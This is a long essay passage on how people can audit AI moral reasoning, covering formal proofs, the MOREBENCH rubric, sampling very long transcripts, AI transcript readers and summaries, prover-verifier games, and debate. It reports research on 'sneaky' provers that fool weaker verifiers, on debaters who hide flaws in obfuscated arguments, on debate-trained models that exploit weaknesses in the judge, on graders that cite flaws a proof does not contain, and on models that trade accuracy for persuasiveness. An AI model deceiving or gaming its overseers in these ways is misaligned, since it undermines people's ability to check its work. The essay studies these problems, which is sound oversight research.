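Even in mathematics, a proof checker cannot tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about formal mathematics, gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because it allows zero, and zero cubed plus zero cubed equals zero cubed. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this, but longer statements are harder to check. When an AI company announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement alone depended on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. Some formal proofs are of the wrong theorem. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's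 main theorem.

Mathematicians can settle such problems by comparing the code with an agreed definition, but there is no agreed definition of "better" or "welfare". Suppose the growth adviser defines "better" as "having more total welfare". All three premises of the mere addition argument then become theorems, and the repugnant conclusion follows without any moral axioms. An auditor who listed every axiom the proof depends on, the check that reassured mathematicians about the Riemann proof, would find nothing wrong. The whole moral dispute would be inside one definition, so an auditor has to read the definitions as critically as the premises.

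The labour of formalisation is no longer the main obstacle. Hales writes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, whereas in 2026 Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. AIs could presumably formalise moral arguments in large numbers. People would then have far more definitions and premises to judge in the same amount of time.

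Formal proof also does little to help weigh one consideration against another. Suppose the official cares about both total and average welfare, and scores each plan on each measure as a fraction of the better plan's figure. The smaller population gets 0.8 for total welfare and 1 for the average. The larger gets 1 for the total and 0.625 for the average. The smaller population wins if total welfare counts for less than about 65 percent of the overall score, and the larger wins if it counts for more. A checker can verify that threshold, but it can't determine how much total welfare should count, whether this is a sensible way to combine the two measures, or whether the official has overlooked a third.

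### Whether moral truths fit together

An auditor could try to test premises indirectly by collecting many of a model's moral judgements and looking for contradictions. Consistency is a powerful test of factual claims. If a model gives 1950 as the year a woman was born and 1955 as the year she earned her university degree, at least one date is almost certainly wrong, and other facts about her life will help show which.

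Optimists about language models assume that truths form a system, in which they are consistent and many support one another. A model could then fill gaps and correct errors in its training data by working out what fits with the rest. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, the philosopher Matthieu Queloz (2025) argues that this may not work in ethics. He draws on philosophers who think that moral truths are largely unsystematic because people have many values that conflict. If they are right, this method helps models less in ethics, and Queloz concludes that people can rely less on models to do their practical thinking for them.

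Bernard Williams discussed cases in which someone ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. Suppose a doctor has promised to attend her daughter's wedding and has promised a dying patient that she will be with him at the end, and both fall on the same afternoon. It seems true that she ought to keep each promise. This leads to a contradiction if we also accept two common principles: that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and that "ought" implies "can". Williams kept both obligations and rejected the first principle. An auditor who treated every such contradiction as an error might make the model drop one of the obligations, and so lose a true judgement.

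The choice of logic can settle a moral question before anyone states a premise. For example, "ought implies can" is a theorem in the logic that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used, so nobody can use that logic to express the view that people sometimes have obligations they cannot meet.

Queloz's argument weakens consistency as a test but doesn't make it useless. If the adviser says the larger population is better overall and later says the smaller one is, no conflict of values can make both statements true. The argument also depends on a starting point that defenders of systematic theories such as utilitarianism reject. They would say the mere addition argument shows that some common moral belief is false, while someone persuaded by Williams might say it shows how badly our values fit together. Even if moral truths form a system, checking for consistency cannot reveal the kind of shared distortion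 Street described.

### Grading moral reasoning with a rubric

Many philosophers would not try to formalise ethics. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar calls the idea of translating Kant's categorical imperative into a programming language "obviously ludicrous". Lazar studies whether models can recognise and understand moral reasons, without assuming that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers.

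The largest attempt to grade transcripts this way is *MOREBENCH* (2025), a set of 1,000 moral scenarios with 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about them. In some scenarios a person asks an AI for advice, and in others the AI has to act by itself. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each scenario. A criterion might require the reasoning to mention a particular stakeholder or explain a particular trade-off. The experts weighted each criterion from 3 (critically important) to minus 3 (critically harmful). A second expert reviewed each scenario's criteria, and an AI judge decided which ones each transcript met.

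Models did best at avoiding illegal or harmful advice, satisfying 81 percent of the criteria on average. They did worst at explaining how moral considerations bear on one another, at 48 percent (the paper's text gives 41.5 percent, but the results for individual models support the higher figure). In one scenario about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to identify that relying on the tutors could stunt students' independent thinking and so harm their tournament results. Scores on mathematics, programming and general reasoning tests did not predict scores on this test. Models did better when asked to reason within Kantian ethics and utilitarianism, at about 65 percent, than within virtue ethics, at 58 percent.

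The models date from 2025, and comparisons between them need care. The researchers could read full transcripts from open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, but usually had only summaries for models such as GPT-5. The largest model in a family was often not the best, and the researchers suggest that larger models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If so, the benchmark partly measures how much a model writes. The AI judge also makes mistakes. In its worst category, it scored about 76 on a 100-point measure of accuracy against human experts.

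The researchers also tested whether the rubrics favoured particular conclusions. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote high-quality arguments for one option, and other experts wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite one. The two sets of arguments had almost the same average score, 0.53 and 0.55. This suggests that a model can't raise its score simply by guessing which side the graders prefer, which is good for a test of reasoning. However, a high score gives an auditor little reason to think that the conclusion is right, since an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion would have scored about as well.

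A rubric can reward a transcript for discussing a trade-off, but two transcripts could discuss it equally well and weigh it very differently. The scores also don't show whether the discussion affected the decision, so an adviser told to favour growth could meet every criterion and recommend the larger population regardless.

Rubrics are least useful for judging moral ideas that people have not thought of yet. The experts could only write criteria for considerations that they or their reviewers thought of, and more than 80 percent of the experts came from the United States, Britain and Canada. If an AI noticed a morally important fact that they had all overlooked, no criterion would reward it. For example, a rubric written by the best philosophers in Aristotle's Athens might have given no credit for objecting to slavery.

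## When there is too much to read

Formal proofs and rubrics let machines do much of the checking, but people still have to read and judge the premises and definitions in a moral argument. A transcript may be too long for a person to read even if every sentence is easy to understand. At 250 words a minute, a fairly typical speed for ordinary prose, a person would need about 667 hours, or nearly 17 weeks of full-time work, to read ten million words.

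AI systems already write this much on a single task. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to produce a publishable machine-learning paper. It generated almost 13 million tokens, or roughly ten million words, and 89 percent of them came from sub-agents, other AI workers given tasks by the main one. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an unsuccessful attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, three months before it was proved. The attempt took 31 million tokens and led to progress on a related problem. If a token is about three quarters of a word, that would take some 1,550 hours to read, and longer in practice because much of the output was presumably code and mathematics.

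A mathematician can check the proof Claude eventually wrote without reading about the 650 ideas it tried first, none of which worked. Abandoned ideas matter more in a moral inquiry, because a reader who doesn't know what the model considered and dropped can't tell whether its search was even-handed.

### Reading a sample

Financial auditors usually check a sample of transactions and use the errors they find to estimate the errors in the accounts as a whole. This works when errors are spread through the accounts, and one wrong invoice usually changes the total very little. Sampling the steps of a reasoning transcript is less reliable, because a single bad step can make the whole argument fail and the sample may miss it.

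Suppose the growth adviser writes ten million words, or about 20,000 pages, on population ethics. On one page, it assumes that a life is worth living if the person would not choose to end it. Many miserable people would not choose to end their lives, so the adviser counts their lives as adding to total welfare, which is enough to give the larger population the higher total. An official who reads a random 5 percent of the pages has a 5 percent chance of seeing that assumption, and would need to read 95 percent of them to have a 95 percent chance.

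If a transcript had 20 flaws scattered independently through it, reading 5 percent of it would turn up at least one about 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find out whether an adviser is generally careless, but it would probably miss a single decisive mistake by a mostly careful one.

Readers can choose pages deliberately instead of at random. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends sampling transcripts of different lengths, reading extra examples of rare but important kinds, and looking at the text on either side of a moment of interest. To check an argument, a reader would naturally start from the conclusion and work back through everything it depends on. That would lead the official to the assumption about lives worth living if the adviser referred back to it. If the adviser adopted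 the assumption on page 300 and then relied on it without mentioning it again, nothing in the later text would direct the official to that page.

Even much shorter transcripts are hard to trace in this way. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes how people said they look for errors in chains of thought. Participants had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model had corrected itself or followed several branches, and many found the text too long and repetitive to form a clear picture of it. Some looked for errors in the model's initial plan, others in its key assumptions, and others in passages where it repeated itself.

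### Dividing the work

A hundred readers could take 100,000 words each and finish in less than seven hours. But they would miss flaws that appear only when the parts are compared. One reader might approve a passage in which the adviser defines welfare as getting what one wants, while another approves a forecast based on surveys of how happy people feel. Each passage is reasonable on its own, but the surveys don't measure whether people get what they want.

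To be sure of catching such mismatches, someone would have to read every part alongside every other part. A hundred parts make 4,950 pairs, which would take 66,000 hours to read, about a hundred times as long as reading the transcript once. Mathematicians avoid this by stating exactly what each part of a proof establishes, so that people working on other parts can use the result without reading its proof.

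The classification of the finite simple groups shows how well this works and how it can go wrong. Groups are mathematical objects that describe symmetry, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. The theorem lists every finite simple group. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, which runs to more than 10,000 pages in several hundred journal articles.

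Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one case, the quasithin groups, was missing. Geoffrey Mason had written a manuscript of several hundred pages on it but never finished or published it. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap only in 2004, with two volumes totalling about 1,200 pages. Someone could have checked every step in every published article without finding a mistake that revealed the gap, because the proof relied on a part that had never been finished.

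The theorem turned out to be true, but few people have ever known the whole proof, and many of those who did were nearing the end of their careers when the gap closed. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set out to rewrite most of the proof as a single series of books. The first volume appeared in 1994, and the series was still unfinished thirty years later.

A team reading a moral transcript would likewise need someone to track what each part relies on from the others and check that another part supplies it. This would be harder than in mathematics, because two readers could both approve a claim about welfare while understanding "welfare" differently.

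### Letting AI do the reading

When AI writes transcripts faster than people can read them, the obvious response is to have AI read them too. The research organisation Transluce makes Docent, which summarises, groups and searches transcripts. Docent can also investigate a whole collection of runs and write a report that cites the runs behind each claim. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Meridian Labs built a similar tool, Inspect Scout. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes the tool's scanners, which take part of a transcript and return a result such as a label or a count. Some scanners look for fixed phrases, and others use a language model to answer a question about the text. Inspect Scout can run them on thousands of transcripts in parallel.

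These tools could help find flaws that show up only when parts of the transcript are compared. A scanner could pick out every passage in which the adviser says what welfare is or how to measure it, and the official could read those passages side by side. Reading 200 passages averaging 250 words each would take a little over three hours.

Finding out what is absent from a transcript is harder. Pilditch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label each of the main agent's 580 outputs in the machine-learning run by the kind of research activity it contained. Only two were labelled as forming hypotheses. The agent may have formed very few, but each output could have only one main label, so the labels may have missed hypotheses that came up during other work. Opus 4.7 labelled every output five times and gave the same label each time for 82 percent of them. Pilditch and colleagues caution that this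 agreement does not show the labels are right, since a model can make the same mistake five times.

AI models have helped readers find real flaws in a long proof within hours. On the day Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had told him about problems they had found with AI models' help. But the draft was easy to fault. According to *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, Masullo knew that the draft contained many errors, and the part that should have led to the final conclusion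 was only a placeholder.

If an AI tells a mathematician that a particular calculation is wrong, the mathematician can check it without knowing how the AI found the error or how reliable the AI usually is. But if an AI reads 20,000 pages and reports no flaws, there is no specific claim to check. How much to trust that report depends entirely on how often the AI finds flaws when they are there.

That rate can be low. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested whether models could identify the step at which researchers had inserted an error into an AI agent's run. GPT-4.1 named the right step 59 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 57 percent, though neither is among the strongest models now available. When they were wrong, they usually picked a later step, typically by about eight steps. An AI reading the growth adviser's transcript might similarly object to a strange verdict about miserable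 lives and overlook the assumption that led to it. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models were substantially worse at locating the first error in the longest quarter of runs.

Good instructions can make a large difference. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the records of a simulated customer-support desk. Some of the faults did not change the final reply, so a model that saw only the customer's request and the reply could not tell those runs from clean ones. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it caught all of these faults and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. But the support desk had exact rules, so every step was clearly right or wrong. An AI checking the steps of a moral argument would often have to make a moral judgement.

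### What summaries omit

Most people would read a summary instead of the passages that a scanner selects, and the summary might leave out a condition that the conclusion depends on. Suppose the adviser concludes that the larger population is better as long as its average welfare stays above 4. If the summary leaves out the welfare condition, the official may approve a plan that the adviser's argument does not support.

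AI summaries often drop qualifications of this kind. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the texts did, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in summaries by models as in summaries by people.

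Summaries can also omit unpopular views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions and had 18 models summarise them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. If a moral transcript contained fifty considerations in favour of a conclusion and one strong objection, a summariser that allocates space by how often points come up would probably omit the objection.

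A second AI could compare the summary with the transcript, but models are much worse at noticing what is missing than what is wrong. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this with notes on medical consultations. They made faulty copies of accurate notes and checked whether AI judges, given the consultation transcript, rated the faulty copy lower. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the fault was an added or altered statement, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was a missing fact. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to AI.

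The AI got better at finding omissions when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, which replaces an open question about what is missing with many specific ones. Rewording the instructions and letting several judges vote did not solve the problem. The version that caught the most found only 37 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6 percent of complete notes.

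*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) looks for omissions by changing the source instead of searching the summary. If the source says that "nearly three quarters" of schools did well, the method changes this to "nearly two thirds" and measures how much the probability that a language model assigns to the same summary drops. A large drop suggests that the summary includes the fact, and little change suggests that it omits it. Given one summary with the fact and one without, the method ranks them correctly 76 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the best method that examines only the text. But much of its success comes from sensitivity to wording, and the figure fell to about 60 percent after adjusting for the effect of harmless paraphrases.

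Both methods work best for facts that somebody can list in advance, such as a dose or a percentage. They are less suited to summaries of moral transcripts, because an official who could already list every consideration such a summary should include would have little need for it.

### Training models to write for weaker readers

Developers could also try to make the text easier to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this for school mathematics problems, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger model, the prover, wrote the solutions and was rewarded when they convinced the verifier, provided they were correct in its "helpful" role or incorrect in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated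 the process.

Over several rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became easier for people to check in a limited time. People became worse at judging the sneaky solutions. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a drawback the researchers called a legibility tax. A variant from 2026, the decoupled prover-verifier game, tries to avoid the tax by leaving the original model unchanged and training another to translate its solutions into a form the verifier can check.

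The translated version would suit an auditor who wants a record of arguments, and the original transcript would not have to be written to please a reader. But as a record of what caused the conclusion, the translation would be no better than any other explanation a model writes afterwards.

Applying the method to ethics raises a more basic problem. The helpful and sneaky provers differ only in whether their solutions are correct, which the researchers could check because school mathematics problems have known answers. If nobody can say which moral conclusions are correct, the training can reward a model only for convincing the verifier. That would remove the difference between the two provers and probably produce a model that is very good at persuading readers less capable than itself.

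### Who checks the assistant

An official who reads a 20-page report on a 20,000-page transcript has to trust the AI that wrote it. A second AI could audit the first, perhaps by arguing against it, but the official would then have to trust the second AI or have a third check it. Pilditch and colleagues point out that AI judges can make an evaluation more opaque, because they produce more text for people to interpret and their mistakes can be hard to verify.

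*How the one-half result was found* (2026), Anthropic's published record of its earlier work on the Riemann hypothesis, takes 68 pages to cover three and a half hours of work by one of about 60 sub-agents. At that rate, records of all the sub-agents would fill about 4,000 pages. The document omits the sub-agent's private reasoning, but a reader can still follow most of the argument because the sub-agent had been told to keep notes in files. Claude wrote the document's explanatory notes and the short summaries that replace 47 of the sub-agent's actions. A reader can check many of the explanatory notes against the messages they cite by number. The summaries are harder to check because the document leaves out most of the commands and results they describe.

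DeepSeek met the same regress when it trained a model to grade mathematical proofs for *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). It rewarded the grader for giving a proof the right score, so the grader could earn the full reward even if it justified the score with flaws that the proof did not contain. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to check whether the flaws were real. The average quality of the grader's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, but the additional model measured that quality. Mathematicians can end the regress with a proof checker small enough for people to trust, but nobody has anything comparable for moral arguments.

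The official could instead try to measure the assistant's reliability by checking a random sample of its judgements. This could reveal mistakes that are spread throughout its work, but not a failure to spot one decisive flaw. An assistant that approved every page of the adviser's 20,000-page transcript would be wrong only about the page containing the flaw, and the official would almost certainly find no mistakes in the sample.

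A better test is to plant flaws in copies of the transcript and count how many the assistant finds, as Mohammadi did with the support desk. Suppose the transcript has a 20 percent chance of containing a decisive flaw, and the assistant finds 80 of 100 planted ones without raising false alarms. If it then finds nothing wrong with the original, the chance of a decisive flaw falls to about 5 percent. If it had found only 30 of the planted flaws, the chance would fall to about 15 percent.

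This requires real flaws to be about as easy to find as planted ones. People can plant only the kinds of mistake they already recognise. An assistant could be good at finding those and still miss others, especially if it shares the adviser's blind spots. The official could easily plant a contradiction, a misquoted forecast or an unsupported step. But to plant the assumption that a life is worth living if the person would not choose to end it, the official would first have to realise that the assumption is questionable.

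## Arguments too hard for human readers

An official with unlimited time could read all 20,000 pages of the growth adviser's transcript and still be unable to judge its arguments. A step might compare two theories that the adviser had just invented, or depend on a distinction that takes years of training to grasp. People who want AIs to take over moral thinking should expect such arguments, because they hope for AIs that are better at philosophy than anyone alive.

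### Grading each new generation

Bentham's Bulldog's hand-off essay left open how people could be sure of an AI's competence. A second essay for Forethought, *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), offers some answers. The author thinks there is perhaps a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One proposal, the "escalating ladder", assumes that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. For example, someone who could never have written *Reasons and Persons* can still tell that Parfit was doing philosophy very well.

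Human philosophers would first design tests and grade AIs on them, and developers would modify the AIs to do better. If philosophers can recognise work somewhat above their own level, this should produce AIs that are somewhat better than most philosophers. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would score the quality of the reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusion. Developers could also train several different AIs this way and trust the conclusions they converged on.

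The example of Parfit is less helpful than it seems, because readers today can draw on forty years of criticism of his book, while the first people to grade an AI's new moral theory would have to judge it without any.

Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ladder might fail, because at some level an AI might no longer be able to recognise philosophy better than its own. The ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian may also be equally good philosophers, in which case greater competence could lead to several different moral views. The MOREBENCH results give this second worry some support, since experts' arguments for opposite sides of the same dilemmas received almost the same scores. Graders who reward only good reasoning may have no reason to prefer an AI that reaches the right conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog replies that anyone competent enough in biology can see that evolution is true, and that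 moral theories are presumably similar, but biologists had fossils and breeding experiments to help them choose between theories.

Graders also make mistakes, and these may not cancel out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that in 14 of 20 conditions, at least 70 percent of AI judges' errors were endorsements of wrong answers rather than rejections of right ones. A grader like this would reward a new AI for mistakes that the grader cannot see, and that AI would then grade the next one. If each generation has a 95 percent chance of passing on sound standards, the chance that the standards are still sound after ten generations is about 60 percent. Human philosophers may be able to check only the first few generations.

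### Two AIs argue before a judge

A grader who misses a flaw may still recognise it when someone points it out. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate that relies on this. Two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or another AI, decides who won. Developers train the debaters to win, hoping that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie and that the debaters will therefore learn to tell the truth.

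The debaters can narrow the argument down to a point that the judge can check, so the judge does not have to understand all of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a long piece of software. Its opponent claims that one function gives the wrong result. The dispute moves to a single step in that function, then to some standard code that the step relies on, and finally to which version of that code is in use, which the judge can look up without reading anything else.

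A debate might expose the growth adviser's assumption on page 300 in the same way. An opponent could trace the larger population's high total welfare back to that page and ask the official whether a life must be worth living if the person living it would not choose to end it. The official could answer without understanding the other 19,999 pages. The opponent would also have a motive to look for such flaws, as Merton thought rival scientists did.

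### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for the opponent to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater still claims that RSA-2048 is prime. The debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to say which. If the judge asks about one range, the dishonest debater divides it into smaller ranges and makes the same claim about each. Almost every range the judge checks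 will contain no factor. The dishonest debater can also insist that the proof behind the quick test contains a mistake somewhere, and the judge will find it hard to tell this complaint from the honest debater's.

A judge could probably learn to distrust this trick, but Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones for all the physics questions they had been studying. The dishonest debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue for the claim and use it to support their answer. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer will have made plenty of false claims that sound reasonable. An opponent who knows that the answer is wrong may only be able to say that each step has a small chance of being the flawed one.

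Small doubts add up in a long argument. If an argument needs all of its 100 steps, a judge who is 99 percent sure of each should be only about 37 percent sure that they are all correct, assuming errors are independent. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument if it is short enough for them to find a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to overturn it. They believed many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

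The honest debaters in these tests at least knew that their opponents' answers were wrong. In a moral debate, the honest side's only reason to reject an argument may be that its conclusion seems unacceptable.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the honest side can win without locating the flaw. One AI, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, states how likely each part of it is to be true. They proceed as follows:

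1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover divides the question into a few smaller claims that together settle it. The estimator gives probabilities for these claims, including the chance that they are all true.
3. The prover chooses one of the claims to examine next, and predicts whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
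4. They repeat the process with that claim, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

The prover earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. An error shows up when the estimator's later probabilities conflict with its earlier ones, or when the person at the end disagrees with it. In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator can give each of the two claims about factors an even chance of being true, and give a near-zero chance that both are. The prover cannot show that either even chance is too high or too low without finding a factor, so it earns no points by hiding the flaw.

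Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can match a dishonest prover with moderate extra computation, as long as each question is divided into only a few claims. An honest prover is sure to win only if it can answer every claim that comes up and its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. A chain of 100 necessary claims has a ρ of 100, so a 1 percent doubt about each claim could leave no confidence in the conclusion. If two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it worked, the conclusion that most studies found this has a ρ of 4, so a 1 percent doubt about each study leaves at most a 4 percent doubt about the conclusion.

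If the only arguments for a true conclusion are unstable, the prover loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones. (An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem until three of the co-authors fixed it.)

Many philosophical arguments are long chains. The mere addition argument reaches the repugnant conclusion only if its premises hold in every round, so a prover that relied on it would probably lose even if the conclusion were true. A prover would do better defending a conclusion supported by many separate considerations. A government might reasonably prefer to act only on conclusions with that kind of support, but it would then have to reject any real moral discovery that rested on a single argument that fails if any step does.

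The method also relies on the human judgement at the last step being correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want future methods to handle systematic human errors, which seem especially likely in ethics. If a debate ended with the question of whether flipping the switch is as bad as pushing the hiker, the winner might depend on which case the judge read first.

### How much debate helps human judges

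Experiments with people give debate modest support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements about ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life. In one condition, participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent. In another, participants questioned a single AI that argued for either the true or the false statement, and their accuracy went from 51 to 49 percent.

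Guessing would be right half the time, so 58 percent is not very impressive. The debate group had started about ten points behind the other group, so it finished only nine points ahead despite gaining more than 16. Combining several people's answers and giving more weight to the more confident people produced the best result, an increase from 46 to 65 percent. Letting people discuss the debate with one another afterwards made no difference.

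*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half were sceptical. The judges' accuracy rose from 63 to 70 percent when two AIs debated a claim, and fell from 61 to 60 percent when a single AI argued for an assigned side.

The results for AI judges are less encouraging, which matters for the escalating ladder because AIs would do most of the grading. Carro and colleagues found that reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72 to 48 percent. They also formed panels of seven AI judges and instructed some to start with true beliefs about the topic and others with false ones. When all seven were copies of the same model, outnumbered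 judges gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 percent of the time. When the panel mixed different models, they gave up a right answer 11 percent of the time and a wrong one 28 percent of the time. AIs that grade other AIs' philosophy should therefore probably not all be copies of one model.

Whoever the judge is, an opponent who exposes a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) makes this point and notes that even trained judges are prone to anchoring, hindsight bias and statistical mistakes.

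### Debates without an answer key

Researchers can calculate these percentages only because they know which statements are true. For moral questions, they can record who won a debate but not who was right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied such debates in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They started with 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, and kept the 145 on which four AI models gave consistent answers even after rewording. For instance, the models always put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise.

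The researchers then described a judge who was likely to disagree with a model's own view, and let the model choose which side to defend. Models tended to choose the side the judge would favour. A neutral AI judged the debates, and models were more persuasive when they defended their own views. But when another AI compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated those that went against the model's views as better, particularly in clarity and relevance.

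If AIs argue more persuasively for what they believe, debate might at least reveal their beliefs. But the judge was also a language model, and may have agreed with the debaters' views. Even if the effect is real, it would only show people what the AIs think about a moral question. People would still need a reason to believe the AIs are right.

Debate is still useful for the parts of a moral argument that have answers. An opponent could show that the growth adviser contradicted itself, or that the evidence supported a forecast of 3.5 instead of 5. It could also raise a moral objection that the official had not considered.

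Without an answer key, researchers lose a way to notice when debate has stopped working. Carro and colleagues (2026) mention an experiment in which training AIs through debate improved their mathematics but also taught them to exploit weaknesses in the judge. In mathematics, researchers can detect this by comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct answers. In a moral debate, an AI that had learned to exploit the judge would look the same as one that kept winning because it was right.

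### Whether convincing arguments are more likely to be true

Readers who can't judge an argument step by step may fall back on how convincing it seems overall. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published three experiments in which almost 77,000 people discussed political issues with AI models. Training the models to persuade made them up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 percent more so. The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also reduced accuracy.

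People cannot assume that an AI trained to be more convincing has become more truthful, though this does not mean that persuasive arguments are usually wrong. The models persuaded people largely by supplying a lot of information, so a reader impressed by the detail in a moral transcript may be persuaded for the same reason.

By a rough estimate from Rahman and colleagues' results, a judge's change of mind was weak evidence that the AI arguing for it was right. In 223 sessions, a single AI argued against the judge's first answer. About 75 percent of judges changed their minds when the AI was right, and about 51 percent did when it was wrong. Judges changed their minds in about 133 sessions, but ended up with the right answer in only 62 of those. This is partly because most of the judges in the 223 sessions had been right to begin with, but a wrong AI was still about two thirds as likely as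 a right one to persuade the judge.

The evidence would be weaker still if someone had selected the transcript for its effect on readers. Suppose the company behind the growth adviser generates ten transcripts, tests them on volunteers, and gives the official the one that convinced the most people. The official will probably find it convincing too, whatever its merits. Training can have the same effect if developers reward a model whenever readers approve of its reasoning. An auditor should ask whether anyone selected the transcript or trained the model to win readers' approval. This is another reason to keep the raw transcript, even if a version written for the public is much easier to follow.

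### Extending human concepts to new cases

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes about these problems in a personal capacity. His *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes philosophy as partly a way to decide how familiar concepts apply in unfamiliar situations. For example, people have a fair idea of what counts as manipulating a friend, but much less of what would count as manipulation by an AI that could predict a person's reaction to anything it might say.

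Carlsmith compares ethics with other subjects in which people can't easily test an argument. Nobody can immediately check a forecast about the next ten years, but people can check it when the ten years are over, and forecasters can practise on shorter or older predictions. Ethics never provides this kind of feedback. People can see moral opinion change and sometimes converge, but they can't tell from this whether it has converged on the right view.

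An AI could ask people what they think, but Carlsmith sees several obstacles. The case may be too complicated for them to understand, or there may be no time. The AI may also know that people will say one thing if it describes the case one way and the opposite if it describes it another way. Philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study changed their answers in this way when a description counted deaths instead of survivors. An AI that could predict this would effectively choose the philosophers' answer by choosing the wording, even if it sincerely wanted their guidance. The same problem would arise at the end of a debate, when someone has to put the final question to a human judge.

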